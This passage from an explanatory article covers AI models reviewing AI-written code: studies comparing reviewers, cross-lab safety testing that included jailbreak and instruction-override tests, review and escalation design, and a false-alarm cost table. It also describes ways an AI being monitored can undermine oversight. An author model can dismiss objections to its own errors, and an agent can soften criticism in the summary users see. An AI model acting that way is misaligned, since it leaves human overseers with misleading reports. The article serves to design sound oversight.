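Reviewers don't appear to be more lenient towards code from the same product, but these results aren't good evidence that they are stricter either. Most pull requests in the two groups got similar numbers of comments, and a minority with very many comments raised the same-product averages. Those pull requests may have been larger changes. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb had no way to tell which comments were correct, and they say the results should not be read as causal.

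The median wait for a first review was 1.2 minutes when a different product reviewed the work and 4.7 minutes when the same product did. This gap probably reflects which products did the reviewing rather than how they treated their own work. Copilot, whose median was 17.7 minutes, did most of the same-product reviews, while faster reviewers such as Gemini Code Assist were more common in the cross-product group. Timestamps were also missing for about two thirds of the same-product reviews.

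The product's name also doesn't identify the model, because one product can run models from several developers, as Copilot CLI does, and two products can run the same model. The study therefore shows that AI review of AI-written code has become common, but not whether a reviewer from another model family finds more faults. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb suggest testing this by planting known defects in realistic pull requests, then having them reviewed by the model that wrote the code, a related model and an unrelated one.

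### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Developers can also review one another's models directly. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models, after relaxing some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

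OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them. The models were less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training, than o3 and o4-mini were. They declined to answer as much as 70% of the time on questions meant to provoke invented facts. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models appeared seriously misaligned, but that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse.

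An outside reviewer is useful mainly because it brings different tests. When Anthropic reviewed OpenAI's models, it tried situations, such as whistleblowing, that OpenAI's tests did not prioritise. OpenAI said that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched OpenAI's research priorities, so much of the benefit was confirmation.

A test written for one developer's models may miss weaknesses in another's. In one test, OpenAI replayed to Claude, word for word, conversations that people had written to exploit the weaknesses of particular models. Claude did well, but people attacking it directly might have found other weaknesses. In one jailbreak scenario, Claude looked worse than o3 until OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. OpenAI warned against exact comparisons because each company knows its own models better than the other's.

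### Who sees what, and who decides

Several reviewers can give their first verdicts separately or see one another's. *The Star Chamber* (2026), a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, describes a tool that offers both options. Normally, Claude, GPT and Gemini review the code without seeing each other's comments. In debate mode, each model then receives an anonymous summary of all the comments and reviews the code again. The tool's developer believes that naming the reviewers would anchor the discussion, but gives no measurements.

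Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, measured the effect of sharing findings in a review system that combined model families. The system found the planted defect in 18 of 24 runs when second-round reviewers saw the other family's findings, and in 22 of 24 when they did not. The runs covered only eight cases, so the difference could easily be chance. Two sets of first-round reviews with identical prompts had differed by more, finding the defect 15 and 20 times. Separate first verdicts still seem the better default, since reviewers can exchange findings later but can't give an independent verdict once they have read them. A developer with only one reviewer can get some of the same protection by having it write tests from the requirements before it opens the code.

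Reviewers' findings shouldn't go to a vote as answers do. In Song's experiment, Claude or GPT-5.4 found 85 of the planted errors, but only 35 of those were found by both, so requiring agreement would have excluded 50 real errors. *The Star Chamber* lists unanimous findings first and keeps the rest. Its developer reports that an issue only one model raised is sometimes the most valuable.

Someone then has to settle the disputes. In Rubber Duck, the model that wrote the code decides, so it can dismiss objections to its own mistakes. In Critique, the reviewer makes the final decision, which is also risky, as Codex's treatment of Claude's programs shows. A third model can give another opinion, but it may make the same error. Where possible, it is better to ask the reviewer for an input on which it expects the program to fail, then run the program on that input. This shows what the program does,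 though people may still have to decide whether that behavior is correct.

Whether a single objection should stop the work depends on the kind of objection. In the software that *The Star Chamber* is part of, automatic checks block any work that breaks a definite rule, such as never storing passwords in the code, until someone fixes the problem. The models' opinions on design are only advice.

### What false alarms cost

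Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes contain a serious fault. A reviewer objects to 60% of the faulty changes and 10% of the sound ones. Every objection stops the change until a person spends 20 minutes checking it. A second reviewer has the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the first one's.

| Rule for stopping a change | Faults caught | False alarms | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
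| The only reviewer objects | 60 | 90 | 50 |
| Either of two reviewers objects | 84 | 171 | 85 |
| Both reviewers object | 36 | 9 | 15 |

With one reviewer, most objections are wrong, because there are nine times as many sound changes as faulty ones. Each fault caught takes 50 minutes of checking, which is worthwhile if a fault that reaches users takes a day to repair. Letting a second reviewer stop the work catches 24 more faults but takes 35 more hours, or nearly an hour and a half per fault. Real reviewers tend to miss the same faults, so each extra fault caught would take even longer. In Song's experiment, the reviewers found 85 errors between them, while independent reviewers with the same individual scores would have found about 96.

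If the author improves and only 10 of the 1,000 changes are faulty, one reviewer catches six faults and raises 99 false alarms. People then spend almost six hours checking objections for each fault caught, and they may start to dismiss objections without reading them.

A wrong objection does less harm if it is only a comment. Kwon quotes the instructions of a code-review tool, in which the model that filters comments is told to lean towards keeping them. The reason given is that a wrong comment takes up a few seconds of the reader's time, whereas nobody learns about a correct one that the filter removed. A strict filter can also make a reviewer look more accurate than it is, because the reported error rate covers only the comments that remain. Developers who filter comments should therefore save the removed ones and check a sample.

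### When to call a person

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-written pull requests on GitHub get no review, and that AI agents dominate the reviews that do take place. If people can read only a small part of the work, rules have to direct them to the part where they are most useful. Four situations seem to justify calling someone:

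- The author rejects an objection that the reviewer considers serious, and no test settles it.
- The two models are still arguing after a fixed number of rounds.
- The change would be hard to undo, for example because it deletes data. A person should see it even if both models approve.
- A random draw selects the change from those the reviewer approved.

In the first two cases, the person should read the objection itself. In Copilot, the agent under review writes the summary of Rubber Duck's criticism that the user sees, and it may leave out or soften a point it failed to understand.

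The random draw is meant to catch mistakes that the author and the reviewer share, since the reviewer doesn't object to these. In the example with one reviewer and 100 faulty changes, 850 changes pass and 40 of them are faulty. Checking a random 50 of the 850 would take about 17 hours and find two or three faults on average.
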